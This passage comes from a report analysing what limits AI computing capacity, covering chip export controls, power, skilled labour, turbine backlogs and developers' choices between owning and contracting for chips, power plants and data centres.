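Chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence, and some weaker chips do too if they pack enough computing into a small area. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and multiplying 2,000 by 8 gives its score of about 16,000. Nvidia designed the H20 for China. It scores about 2,400 but has fast memory, so it is much better at inference than at training. The US government blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the sales. The limit on China can therefore change with one US government decision.

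Chinese companies' behaviour is the best evidence that they lack chips rather than power. They have rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, where the new restrictions apply, although China has far more electricity. Some of that computing may serve customers in the region rather than make up for a shortage in China. DoNews reports that Nvidia now requires overseas cloud companies signing new contracts to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers.

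The Gulf states have money, energy and land, but they also need US permission to buy the best chips. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the US Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. At 3 kW per chip, G42's allowance would use about 105 MW, or 2% of the campus's planned power. Chip permission could therefore hold the region back, but these figures don't show that it does now, because later licences may have allowed much more and the campus will take years to build.

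Europe can buy the chips but has trouble with power. Goldman notes that OpenAI paused its Stargate data centre in the United Kingdom in April 2026, citing energy costs. Price alone is a weak explanation, because tripling the cost of electricity adds only about 14% to the annual cost of a data centre in Epoch AI's model, though a developer that can build elsewhere may still refuse to pay the extra. Grid access is a firmer limit in some places, such as the Dublin area, where Ireland's grid operator said in 2022 that it was unlikely to connect new data centres before 2028.

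| Actor | Most likely limit in late 2026 | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Powered buildings at particular sites | Stored racks, paid housing for workers | High for those sites, medium for the whole company |
| Google | Chip manufacturing | Patel's account of its TSMC allocation | Low |
| Frontier developer that rents | Large, connected clusters already running | Usage quotas, the Colossus 1 deal, AWS reservations | High until October, medium since |
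| Small laboratory | Money, then on-demand capacity | High rents, reports of failed requests for servers | Medium |
| China | Advanced chips | Export controls, renting abroad, ample power | High |
| Gulf states | US permission to import chips | Licences far smaller than planned sites | Low to medium |
| Europe | Grid access and the cost of power | The paused UK project, limits around Dublin | Low to medium |

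## Testing whether the constraints depend on one another

Easing one limit can ease another, leave it unchanged or make it worse, so a planner has to know which limits are linked. Amazon lacks buildings with power partly because electricians and pipefitters are scarce in West Texas, so more of those workers would also ease its power shortage. China has ample power, but that hasn't given it more advanced chips.

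### What counts as dependence

Power depends on labour if adding electricians changes how much power is available, what it costs or how much of it a developer needs. The same test works for any pair of inputs. Dividing each supply by the amount needed for one unit of output shows where a change can enter:

running capacity = min(chips ÷ chips needed, power ÷ power needed, crews ÷ crews needed)

Developers can need two inputs together even if the supply of one doesn't depend on the other. Chips and power are complements, because a developer that gets more power can run its idle chips, which makes them more valuable. But the chip limit doesn't depend on power if TSMC still makes the same number of chips at the same price and each unit of computing takes as many chips as before.

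Simultaneous shortages are weak evidence that the constraints depend on one another. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reports that skilled labour and equipment are both scarce enough to threaten projects backed by big technology companies. A rush of orders would cause both shortages even if the two supplies were independent. The evidence is stronger when two kinds of project need the same workers or machines, or when one supply changes for reasons unrelated to the other and the other changes in response.

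### One pool of electricians and pipefitters

*GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, models the labour that AI construction needs. It assumes 5 person-years of on-site work per megawatt of data centre, 6 per megawatt of power plant and 0.05 per megawatt of transmission. At those rates, a one-gigawatt campus would take 5,000 person-years, and a power plant of the same size another 6,000.

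These figures are assumptions, not measurements, and they are low compared with the 8,600 to 14,300 worker-years estimated for the example campus. The gap is wider for electricians, since CSIS's 1,800 hours per megawatt is about 900 person-years per gigawatt, against 3,400 to 5,700 in the earlier estimate. CSIS may have counted too few electricians because it took its mix of trades from statistics for general building contractors, who often hire specialist firms for electrical work. Its ratio between power-plant and data-centre labour is more useful here than its totals.

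The workforces that build data centres and power plants overlap. The US pipefitters' union has members working on pipelines, data centres and power plants, according to Fortune (2026), so a campus with its own gas plant may need pipefitters for all three. Microsoft has hired electricians who commute from as far as 75 miles away, Fortune reports, so two sites 100 miles apart can compete for the same electricians.

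When the constraints depend on one another, the effects appear in pay and delays. An interviewee told Bisnow that electricians' pay can rise by as much as 25% in a single quarter in places where contractors are working on many data centre campuses at once. The Texas Tribune, as summarised by Tom's Hardware, reports that data centres in Texas pay 75% more than homebuilders do, that the state has about 71,000 electricians, and that homes now take two months longer to finish.

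That evidence meets the test for data centres and housing, but it doesn't show that data centres are delaying power plants. As long as homebuilders are the easiest employers to outbid, data centres and power plants can both grow by hiring workers away from them. PwC's *The real risk to the AI economy* argues that data centres, chip factories and grid projects already compete for the same trades, and estimates that the present workforce would need nearly a decade to complete the backlog of announced US projects. Many announced projects never go ahead, though, so the true backlog is probably much smaller. The clearest link between labour and chips is TSMC's first Arizona factory, which the company delayed because too few workers could install its equipment.

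Power companies and data centre developers also compete for permanent staff. The consultancy Deloitte examined US job postings from 2023 to 2025 for 39 occupations, including engineers, technicians and line workers. More than a third of new postings at power companies and data centre developers were for the same kinds of workers. Data centre postings in these occupations rose 64%, compared with 20% at power companies and 4% across the economy. Postings record attempts to hire, not how many jobs stayed empty.

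High pay on building sites can also reduce the future supply of electricians by drawing instructors away from teaching. CSIS reports that electricians with data centre experience may earn $80,000 to $120,000 in the field, while teaching posts often pay $50,000 to $70,000. It considers the lack of instructors perhaps the most acute limit on training. Raising the pay of 1,000 instructors by $30,000 to $50,000 each to close the gap would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, less than the cost of a week of idle servers at the example campus.

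### One queue for turbines

Gas turbine makers sell to data centres, utilities and gas exporters from the same factories. GE Vernova (2026) reported in October that its turbine orders and reservations had grown from 116 to 122 GW in three months. According to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026), the company plans to keep increasing output after 2028, reaching 30 GW a year in 2030. If output is 27 GW in 2029, the company would make about 106 GW from October 2026 to the end of 2030, and would need until mid-2031 to fill its existing orders and reservations.

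Jaffe (2026) likewise reports deliveries stretching to 2031, and backlogs of 69 GW at Siemens Energy and 35 GW at Mitsubishi. A buyer without a reservation could therefore wait longer than the 36 to 48 months in the example schedule. Some places may become available, because more than half of GE Vernova's 116 GW were reservations rather than firm orders. But the company shipped 3 GW in the second quarter, well short of the 5 GW a quarter needed for a 20 GW annual rate.

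Until the factories expand, every turbine a data centre buys delays later customers. This meets the test for availability, and probably for price. Utility Dive reported that in late 2025 GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, accepted an analyst's estimate of $2,500 per kilowatt for US turbine orders as a fair picture of the market.

Data centres and utilities also buy grid equipment from some of the same suppliers. GE Vernova's electrification division, which supplies utilities, took more than $5 billion of data centre orders in the first half of 2026, over twice its data centre orders for all of 2025. Orders for a campus's transformers and switchgear can therefore compete with orders for the equipment needed by the power lines that would serve it.

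### Electricity for making chips

Chip factories need power before a data centre has anything to plug in. TSMC's *A Practitioner of Green Power* gives the company's energy use in 2025 as 30,990 gigawatt-hours, of which 92.8% was purchased electricity. That is an average draw of 3.3 GW:

30,990 GWh × 0.928 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 3.3 GW

TSMC's electricity use rose about 13% in a year and 59% in four years, but chip factories are still a minor competitor for electricity worldwide. The accelerators sold in 2026 will need about 37 GW of site power. Even if TSMC made only AI chips, making a year's supply would take less than a tenth of the power needed to run those chips.

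Taiwan is different because so much chip production is there. Taipower, the state utility, expects the chip industry's electricity consumption to rise from 52 terawatt-hours in 2026 to 110 in 2035, and its share of the island's electricity from 17% to 30%, according to an internal assessment reported in TrendForce's *AI Demand Drives Semiconductor Electricity Consumption to Double Over Ten Years* (2026). Dividing consumption by share gives island-wide totals of about 306 and 367 terawatt-hours. The chip industry would account for about 58 of the 61 terawatt-hours of growth, but that proportion is approximate because the percentages are rounded.

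Taiwanese companies can usually build or expand a chip factory in two to three years, while large power plants often take more than ten. The government plans about 26 GW of new gas units by 2035, some of which will replace old ones, and Strazik reported turbine negotiations in Taiwan. By competing for turbines, American data centres could in principle delay the power plants that Taiwan needs to make their chips. But if a plant takes ten years to develop, a five-year wait for turbines may not delay it.

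So far the dependence is mostly a forecast. Taiwan's total electricity use fell 0.3% in 2025 while the economy grew 8.76%, according to Eco-Business' *Taiwan raises power demand forecast on AI, chip industry growth*. TrendForce explains that lower use by older industries offset the growth in use by chipmakers. The present strain is regional. Taipower (2025) suspended applications for power from data centres of 5 MW or more north of Taoyuan, citing rapid growth in demand and delays in building the grid there. It did not say that it was saving power for chip factories. Data centres use less than 1% of the island's electricity, according to The Reporter's *Taiwan's Data Centers Still Use Less Than 1% of the Island's Electricity* (2026).

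TSMC's new plants abroad spread its electricity demand across more places. The first phase of its Arizona plant will draw 200 MW, according to Works in Progress, as much as a data centre with about 67,000 accelerators. A utility near such a plant may have to choose whether to connect the plant or a data centre first, even if the country has plenty of power.

### Using one input to save another

Better chips reduce the power that each calculation needs. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* proposes the rule of thumb that AI capability grows with available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system, including memory, networks and software. It concludes that power, rather than chips, now limits new computing. The rule can't establish this, because it would apply equally well where power is plentiful and chips are scarce, as in China. Epoch AI's estimate that computing per watt rises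 40% a year is a better guide to how much power new hardware can save.

Saving power this way requires more chips and sometimes more labour. A developer that replaces its accelerators eases its own power limit but adds to the demand for the newest wafers and memory. Newer racks are also harder to install. CSIS puts AI racks at 40 to 50 kilowatts each, compared with 5 to 10 in older data centres, and they often need liquid cooling. Bisnow reports that chips change so quickly that builders may have to keep redesigning a site until the servers arrive. In a survey by the consultancy Turner & Townsend, only power shortages ranked above design changes as a challenge for developers.

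A developer can avoid waiting for a grid connection by installing gas turbines at the site. At $2,500 per kilowatt, a gigawatt of capacity costs $2.5 billion, about as much as leaving the example campus's servers idle for seven months. By CSIS's ratios, the plant also needs more labour than the data centre, although small turbines delivered nearly complete should need less than the average power plant. The developer may therefore face a shortage of pipefitters instead.

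Prefabrication saves labour on site but requires earlier design decisions. Late chip changes make early decisions risky, because a factory can finish a cooling unit before the developer knows which servers it must cool.

### Competition for the same money

With a fixed budget, anything spent on power reduces what is left for chips. Suppose a developer has $30 billion, enough for the one-gigawatt campus, and then decides to add its own gas plant at $2.5 billion per gigawatt. The same money now builds:

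30 ÷ (30 + 2.5) ≈ 0.92 GW

The developer loses 8% of its planned capacity, or less if the original budget already included some generators. It may lose nothing if it can still borrow. Rising memory prices affect budgets in the same way, because a company that pays more for each accelerator has less to spend on buildings unless it raises more money.

Outsiders can't measure the link between chip spending and researcher hiring well. According to Cunningham and colleagues, one of the biggest gaps in the published data is how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and inference. Even spending totals wouldn't show whether a company hired fewer researchers because it spent the money on chips or because it needed fewer.

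Spending can also increase the supply of a scarce input. Google said a $10 million grant would help increase the number of new electricians by 70%, according to Fortune. The grant is about 0.03% of the cost of one campus, so it would hardly reduce the money available for chips. But 70% is Google's projection, and most of those trainees won't qualify for four or five years.

### AI's effect on physical supply

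Cunningham and colleagues' model includes a feedback loop through the economy, in which AI raises output and some of the extra income pays for more computing. In a more direct loop, AI would design chips, study grid connections or plan construction. The evidence for this direct loop is strongest in computing.

In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs and automatic tests select the best, had improved the way Google assigns work to its machines. The change recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing worldwide, which would equal about 7 MW at a one-gigawatt campus. AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit that Google included in a later TPU. Google has used another AI method to arrange the parts of several TPU generations, though some outside researchers dispute that it beats conventional design software. These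 tools get more computing from each wafer but don't increase the number of wafers TSMC can produce.

PJM and Google announced in April 2025 that they would use AI to speed up planning for grid connections. Figures from Works in Progress put a rough ceiling on the benefit. US power plants that signed connection agreements in 2023 had waited a median of 34 months since applying. If AI made everything before the agreement instantaneous, about 21 months of that year's 55-month median wait would remain. The real saving would be smaller, because developers spend part of the 34 months deciding whether to proceed. In one survey, power developers named transmission construction as the main cause of delay.

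The evidence is weakest for construction planning. At the example campus, land, permits and design take 6 of the 31 months, so instant design would save less than six months. Software might also reduce the time crews spend waiting for materials, but electricians would still have to pull and test the cables. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* similarly forecasts that physical work in science will advance less than digital work by 2030.

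### The developer with 0.8 GW of power

The developer in the first worked example has chips that would draw 1.2 GW, 0.8 GW of connected power and crews that can finish 1.0 GW of data centre in time. Suppose it replaces its chips with ones that do 40% more computing per watt:

0.8 GW × 1.4 = 1.12 GW of the older chips

The site gets as much computing as 1.12 GW of the older chips would provide. It still draws 0.8 GW, so the crews don't have to build any more. At the example campus's hardware prices, however, the new servers and networks cost about $15 billion, and all the older chips sit idle unless the developer can sell them or use them elsewhere.

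Now suppose the developer keeps its old chips and asks for more power. If the power project draws on the same crews, its running capacity becomes:

running capacity = min(0.8 + x, 1.0 − kx)

Here x is the new power in gigawatts, and k is the amount of data centre the crews could have finished instead of each gigawatt of power. If the supplies were separate, k would be zero, and adding 0.2 GW of power would raise running capacity to 1.0 GW.

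| Power project | k | Runs after adding 0.2 GW | Most it can run | Power to add for that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substation, at CSIS's rate for transmission | 0.01 | 1.00 GW | 1.00 GW | 0.20 GW |
| Substation that needs scarce high-voltage electricians | 0.5 | 0.90 GW | 0.93 GW | 0.13 GW |
| Power plant on site, at CSIS's rate | 1.2 | 0.76 GW | 0.89 GW | 0.09 GW |

The value of 0.5 is an assumption. CSIS's figures imply that building a substation takes almost no workers away from the data centre when all trades are counted together. But the few electricians qualified for high-voltage work may also be the ones who have to connect the buildings, in which case the substation could delay the data centre. In the last row, the developer gains 0.2 GW of power but runs only 0.76 GW, less than the 0.8 GW it started with, because the crews have finished only that much of the data centre.

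The loss is temporary if the workers return when the power project ends. The developer could schedule the power work before the busiest months of fitting out, or pay for travelling crews. If several campuses in the region are hiring at once, those crews will be expensive, and some will come from another developer's site.

### How long the limits stay separate

Most of the limits can reasonably be treated as separate over a year or two. TSMC can't use spare power in Texas to make more wafers, and a utility can't use top AI researchers to generate more power, although a developer can to some extent substitute between researchers and computing. Each supplier also works through orders from previous years. Amazon kept receiving racks of chips even while some of its sites lacked power.

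*AI in 2030*, a report by Epoch AI that Google DeepMind commissioned, makes long-range forecasts by projecting each input from its own recent trend. Epoch AI projected that installed chip capacity would grow 2.3-fold a year and the power demand of frontier AI 2.1-fold, and found no compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030. The method is easy to check because each trend has its own data. Its weakness is that the trends come from years when AI was a smaller customer and a developer could buy a few turbines without affecting the wait for them. An industry that needs tens of gigawatts makes that wait longer.

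Epoch AI's projections for chips and power are consistent only if chips become more energy-efficient quickly enough. It expects the computing capacity of AI chips to grow 2.3-fold a year and total AI energy demand to grow 1.6-fold, so computing per unit of energy would have to grow by about 44% a year (2.3 ÷ 1.6). If efficiency improved by only 25% a year, the same growth in chips would require energy use to grow 1.84-fold.

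| Link | When it matters | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crews in the same area | Within days or months | Strong for housing, weaker for power plants |
| Efficient chips and power | With each new generation of chips | Strong |
| Shared turbine queue | Now until at least 2031 | Strong for waiting times |
| Shared budgets | Whenever finance is tight | Weak |
| Taiwan's electricity and chip output | Mostly 2030 to 2035 | Forecasts only |
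| AI and physical supply | Small now, possibly larger over several years | Good for computing, weak for grids and construction |

A company deciding what to do in 2027 can therefore estimate chip deliveries and national power supply separately, but it should count electricians only once across all its local projects. If its plan runs to 2031, it also has to allow for other buyers' turbine orders. After 2031, separate forecasts for chips and power become unreliable, because Taiwan's chip output may depend on power plants that don't yet exist.

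## Deciding which parts of the supply chain to own

A developer that has found its binding constraint can try to own the source of the scarce input. This is *vertical integration*, in which a company takes over work it used to buy from suppliers. Google designs accelerators and has bought an energy company, and Elon Musk's companies plan to manufacture their own chips. Ownership adds computing only if the company takes over the stage that is in short supply. For example, a developer that designs its own chips still needs a factory to make them.

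### When to make and when to buy

The standard argument for ownership starts with investments that are worth much more to one partner than to anyone else. Suppose an energy company spends $2.5 billion on a gas plant beside the example campus, and the plant would be worth only $1 billion to anyone else. Once the plant is running, the developer can demand a lower price, and the energy company is better off accepting any cut that costs it less than $1.5 billion. The developer is also exposed, because losing the power after it has installed its servers would leave it with idle equipment that costs about $370 million a month.

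Economists call this the *hold-up problem*. If the energy company foresees it, the company may refuse to build at all. Oliver Williamson, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for his work on the boundaries of firms, argued that companies tend to bring such investments in-house so that no outside partner can renegotiate the terms.

An owner also has first claim on the output in a shortage. But a supplier with many customers can spread its fixed costs across them and shift capacity from one to another, while an owner has to keep its plant busy with its own orders. Owners also find it harder to change course. Anthropic could decline to renew its lease on 50,000 H200s in November 2026, whereas an owner would have had to find another user for the chips.

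A planner can ask five questions about each input:

1. Would either side's investment lose most of its value if the other walked away?
2. How many other suppliers could deliver by the same date?
3. Would owning this stage add output, or does an earlier stage set the limit?
4. Will the developer need enough, for long enough, to keep the plant or team busy?
5. Who would buy or rent the asset if plans changed?

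The answers below are rough judgements for a large developer.

| Input | Useful to only one partner? | Other suppliers | Earlier stage that may be the limit | Scale needed | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Mostly | Nvidia, AMD, Google | Wafers, packaging, memory | Tens of thousands of chips | Cloud customers, if the company has any |
| Chip factory | Partly | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | EUV machines, technicians | Tens of billions of dollars | Other chip designers |
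| Power plant | Yes, if off-grid | Several, all with long waits | Turbines, transformers | One large campus | The grid, if it has a connection |
| Data centre | Partly | Many | Power, crews | One campus | Other tenants |
| Building crew | No | Many, but busy | Training | Several campuses in a row | Other builders |

### What a chip design buys

Designing a chip costs little compared with filling a data centre. *Anthropic Eyes Custom Chips Amid $30B Claude Surge*, an unsigned summary, puts the development cost at about $500 million, which is best treated as a rough figure. Microsoft claims that its Maia 200 chip gives 30% more performance per dollar than the best hardware it already had. At that ratio, work that needs a $35,000 chip, about the price in the example campus, would cost 23% less, a saving of about $8,100:

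$500 million ÷ $8,100 ≈ 62,000 chips to break even

That is less than a fifth of the campus. Even if only one design in three worked, the company would need about 186,000 chips to recover the cost of all three. Scale is therefore not much of an obstacle for the largest companies. It is harder to get a good chip on time and to get a factory to make it.

The table relies mainly on Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) and Epoch AI's counts. The first five companies don't publish their full development costs.

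| Chip | What the company owns | Computing it delivers | Effect on the chip limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TPU | Design, shared with partners | Almost 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | A separate place in TSMC's queue |
| Amazon's Trainium | Design | About 0.8 million H100-equivalents at its Indiana site alone | A separate place in TSMC's queue |
| Microsoft's Maia | Design | No published total, far less than Google's | Little so far |
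| Meta's MTIA | Design | Hundreds of thousands of chips, for its own apps | Leaves more Nvidia chips for training |
| OpenAI's Jalapeño | Design | A few systems due by the end of 2026 | A share of Broadcom's place in the queue |
| Musk's Terafab | Design and manufacture, both planned | None | Would swap TSMC's queue for ASML's |

TSMC makes the chips for all five existing programmes. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia has about 60% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity in 2026, Broadcom 15% and AMD 11%. Broadcom helps design chips for Google, Meta and OpenAI, so a developer that replaces Nvidia's chips with its own Broadcom design uses Broadcom's share instead of Nvidia's. This can help a developer that is waiting for Nvidia's chips, but it doesn't increase the number of wafers TSMC makes. Amazon's experience suggests that manufacturing is still the limit. In December 2025 the head of AWS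 said that the company had deployed more than a million Trainium chips and was selling them as fast as it could produce them.

A company that designs its own chips also depends on a new supplier that could hold it up. Broadcom and Marvell have about 95% of the market for helping companies design such chips. Google has a supply agreement with Broadcom through 2031, according to Philpot and San Miguel's *The AI ASIC Market, Part 1*, but it also works with MediaTek, which makes it somewhat less dependent on Broadcom.

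OpenAI's inference chip, Jalapeño, shows how a design can ease one limit and not another. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) says that OpenAI is short of data centre power rather than money or floor space, so it designed the chip for work per watt. In tests on several open models, Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt than Nvidia's Blackwell, and more than the best public results for the newer Rubin. OpenAI supplied the figures, though Shan and colleagues watched some of the runs in its laboratory. The tests used fairly short requests, which are easier to tune for than the long ones that agents produce.

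The gain is less clear if wafers are the limit. A Jalapeño processor die has a peak speed of 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, compared with 17.5 quadrillion for a Rubin die of similar size and the same technology generation. OpenAI gets about 23% less peak arithmetic from each die, and has to make up the difference by using a larger share of that peak.

OpenAI (2026) says that Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out, the point at which a design goes to the factory. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring, and expect most of the 2027 output to come at the end of that year. On that schedule, large volumes would arrive about three and a half years after work began in mid-2024. The chip isn't designed for training, so OpenAI will still depend heavily on Nvidia, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

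OpenAI's next goal is 100 MW of Jalapeño chips, or 1% of the 10 GW that OpenAI (2025) planned to deploy with Broadcom by the end of 2029. A two-rack system holds 128 chips and draws about 160 kW, so 10 GW of these systems would contain about 8 million chips. That is almost two-thirds of the 12.4 million accelerators estimated worldwide for 2026, though OpenAI has three more years to obtain them.

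Using a different manufacturer could do more to ease the shortage. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip* that OpenAI disclosed a chip partnership with Samsung in September. Liu reports in *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* that Anthropic has also talked to Samsung. If Samsung has spare leading-edge capacity, making these chips there could add to the world's supply of processors, though the chips would still need memory and packaging.

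### Terafab and the cost of owning a factory

Terafab is the only one of these plans that would take over manufacturing. Musk announced it in March 2026 at an estimated cost of $20 billion, but a filing for a site in Grimes County, Texas, soon put the first phases at $55 billion and the full project at up to $119 billion, Tom's Hardware reported. The upper figure exceeds the roughly $75 billion SpaceX hoped to raise by selling shares, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Flags at Least $55 Billion Investment in Chip Plant* (2026). By August the companies had committed $16.8 billion, less than a third of the cost of the first phases (TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s giant Texas chip factory just got a $16.8 billion commitment*).

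Musk wants Terafab to produce chips in volume in 2028, a schedule he calls "very aggressive" (Deccan Chronicle, *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk*, 2026). TSMC needs nearly two years to add a factory for a process it already runs, and five to seven years to develop and expand a new one. TechRepublic's *Elon Musk’s Texas Chip Plant Could Cost $119B, Filings Show* lists Intel as a partner, so Terafab might save time by using Intel's technology. The project also includes a $3 billion research factory in Austin, which Musk expects to process "maybe a few thousand wafers per month" (SemiWiki). A factory that size can test a process but would add little to world supply.

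Terafab's long-term targets are much harder to believe. It aims to produce a terawatt of computing a year, about 27 times the 37 GW estimated for all accelerators sold in 2026. At Dylan Patel's ratio of 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt, it would need 3,500 machines, which would take ASML 35 years to make at the rate expected for 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* reports a target of a million wafers a month some time after 2032, 700,000 of them for memory. If the other 300,000 are for processors, they would nearly equal the world's leading-edge output in 2025.

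Musk says ASML and other equipment makers will speed up deliveries to Terafab (Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*). Unless ASML also builds more machines, other chipmakers will get theirs later. Terafab would then give Musk's companies a larger share of the world's chips without adding much to the total.

The other danger is that the factory sits idle. Assuming a combined rate of 15% a year, depreciation and interest on the first $55 billion would cost about $8 billion annually whether or not the machines run. At half capacity, the fixed cost per wafer would be twice as high as at full capacity. TSMC can offer a cancelled slot to another customer, but Terafab would depend mostly on demand from Tesla and SpaceX unless it attracted outside chip designers.

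### Power plants and energy companies

The clearest example of buying an energy company is the purchase of Intersect, which develops power plants and data centres together, by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet agreed to pay $4.75 billion in cash and take on debt (Alphabet, 2025). The deal closed on 10 March 2026 (Cleary Gottlieb, *Alphabet Completes $4.75 Billion Acquisition of Intersect Power*, 2026).

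Alphabet gained Intersect's staff and several gigawatts of projects in development or under construction. The deal excluded Intersect's operating plants in Texas and all its California assets (TechInformed). The earlier investors kept the business of selling power to the grid as a separate company, IPX Power (Energy-Storage.news' *Google completes US$4.75 billion Intersect Power acquisition*). The purchase therefore gave Google little or no extra power on the day it closed, but more control over future sites.

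That control could be worth the $4.75 billion price. If it let three one-gigawatt campuses each open a little over four months sooner, the savings from not leaving servers idle would equal that price. But it would save nothing at a site where the buildings or chips were ready later than the power.

One early result is the Meitner Energy Center in the Texas Panhandle. *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center* (Sonal Patel, 2026) describes a data centre with its own wind, solar, gas and storage, which together exceed 1 GW. Building the data centre and its power supply together avoids part of the hold-up problem, because one owner bears the cost if either is late. Google still has to wait for turbines and transformers, as xAI did when it put turbines on its own site.

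Google also owns parts of power projects. It will invest in Steel River, an Arkansas solar and battery project, and buy power from it (Conkling and Scott (2026), in *Our largest solar and battery storage project ever*). Johnson (2026), in *Google inks deal for massive Arkansas solar and storage project*, lists 2.5 GW of generation and 2.9 gigawatt-hours of storage, due in 2029. With five hours of full sun a day, which is generous for Arkansas, the panels would average about 0.5 GW, half of what the example campus draws. The batteries could run that campus for less than three hours. But the project will supply the regional grid, so other customers can use its power if Google's plans change.

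### Building after years of renting

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Renting costs more than building but is faster. Anthropic pays SpaceX $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site. Building as much computing as Colossus 1 holds would cost about $10.6 billion at the example campus's costs. Anthropic can use the rented computing now, while computing it built itself would be ready 31 months after the decision to build.

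The case for building is stronger the longer a developer expects to need the capacity. Anthropic has committed $50 billion to US computing infrastructure, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Explores Custom AI Chip Development*, which also mentions its long-term deal with Google and Broadcom. At $30 billion per gigawatt, including chips, the $50 billion would pay for about 1.7 GW, or nearly 6 GW if it covered only the buildings and site works.

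Data centres are less risky to own than custom chips because other companies can rent them, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. OpenAI has no plans to sell its custom chip, Jalapeño, so it would have no outside buyers ready if its own engineers were disappointed with the chip.

### Hiring and buying teams

A company can own a chip design or a power plant, but its skilled workers can leave. Anthropic hired an important chip engineer from OpenAI before settling on a chip design, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (2026). Terafab hired Gary Jiang, a manager with nearly 18 years at Intel, as a director, according to TechNews' *聘英特爾 18 年資歷經理人任總監，Elon Musk 千億美元 Terafab 計畫展開* (2026). Hiring from other companies brings in experience quickly but doesn't increase the number of chip engineers in the industry.

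Buying a company brings in a team that already works together. Amazon bought the Israeli designer Annapurna Labs in 2015, reportedly for about $350 million, and Annapurna went on to develop Amazon's Trainium chips. Intel paid about $2 billion for another Israeli chip company, Habana Labs, in 2019. The software for Habana's Gaudi 3 chip was immature, and Intel cut its shipment goals by more than 30% in 2024. Amazon probably did better partly because it could put Annapurna's chips in its own data centres, while Intel had to persuade other companies to switch from Nvidia. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, a chip start-up, and hired its founder and other senior staff without acquiring the whole company, reportedly for about $20 billion.

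An in-house construction team makes sense for fewer developers. Employing electricians directly gives a developer little protection, because they can use their skills on any site and can still leave for higher pay. The example campus needs thousands of workers at the peak of construction but probably only a few hundred once it is finished, so only a developer that builds one campus after another could keep the full crew busy. A small permanent group of designers, schedulers and commissioning engineers makes more sense, because it can apply lessons from one campus to the next.

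A company entering a new trade also needs managers who understand it. Alphabet has kept Intersect separate under Intersect's existing chief executive, Sheldon Kimber, so Google's managers should not have to learn how to develop power plants. Terafab has no existing organisation of this kind. Its owners already build rockets, cars and data centres, and it is recruiting chip factory managers while it plans the factory.

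### Google's TPU and Tesla's Dojo

Google is the best example of a company succeeding with chips it designed itself. At the end of 2025 it held about 5 million H100-equivalents of computing power, a quarter of the world's total, and most of that came from its TPUs. The other hyperscalers bought most of their computing from Nvidia. Google says an Ironwood TPU costs it about 44% less to own and run than a GB200 server. Google chose that comparison, but Anthropic's commitment to use up to a million TPUs is some evidence that the chips are good.

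Google and Broadcom have designed seven generations of TPUs since 2014, and Google has always had its own services to run on them. It can now also rent any surplus TPUs to other companies. But designing its own chips hasn't protected Google from the shortage at TSMC.

Tesla spent years building Dojo, a training computer based on its own D1 chip, which TSMC made, then disbanded the team in August 2025. The lead architect left, and about 20 engineers went on to found a start-up, DensityAI. Musk said that "all paths converged to AI6", another Tesla chip, which suggests Tesla had been dividing its engineers between two designs. Dojo had no outside customers to share the cost, and Tesla could buy Nvidia's hardware for training instead.

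Microsoft's experience lies between the two. Its first chip, Maia 100, never ran AI services at scale, reportedly because Microsoft designed it more for image processing than for generative AI. Maia 200 arrived about six months late, after OpenAI asked for changes and members of the chip team left. It now runs OpenAI models. Microsoft still buys chips from Nvidia and AMD, so the delay didn't leave its data centres empty. A developer that relied entirely on its own chip would have had no other supply to fall back on.

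Tesla kept designing its AI5 and AI6 chips after it closed Dojo, and Samsung will make AI6 under a $16.5 billion contract. That arrangement leaves Samsung to pay for the factory and find other customers for it, while Terafab would make Musk's companies responsible for both.

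## Deciding which supplies to secure through contracts and partnerships

Developers secure most of their supplies through contracts, as Tesla does with Samsung. They commit to payments years in advance, and suppliers borrow against those commitments to build capacity. The contract terms determine who pays if the capacity is late or isn't needed when it arrives.

### Who bears which risk

| Agreement | Buyer's main risk | Supplier's main risk | Limit it can ease | Limit it leaves |
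|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term cloud rental | The owner raises the price or takes the chips back | Idle chips when the buyer leaves | Computing needed now | World chip supply |
| Take-or-pay contract | Paying for capacity it doesn't use | The buyer can't pay | Computing in later years | Power and crews at the site |
| Prepayment for chips or memory | Late delivery, or none | New production lines with no later orders | Factory capacity | EUV machines, power |
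| Joint venture | A share of any loss | A share of any loss | Money, or a skill one partner lacks | Anything neither partner controls |
| Supplier's investment in the buyer | Dependence on one supplier | Losing the sale and the investment together | Money | Wafers, power |
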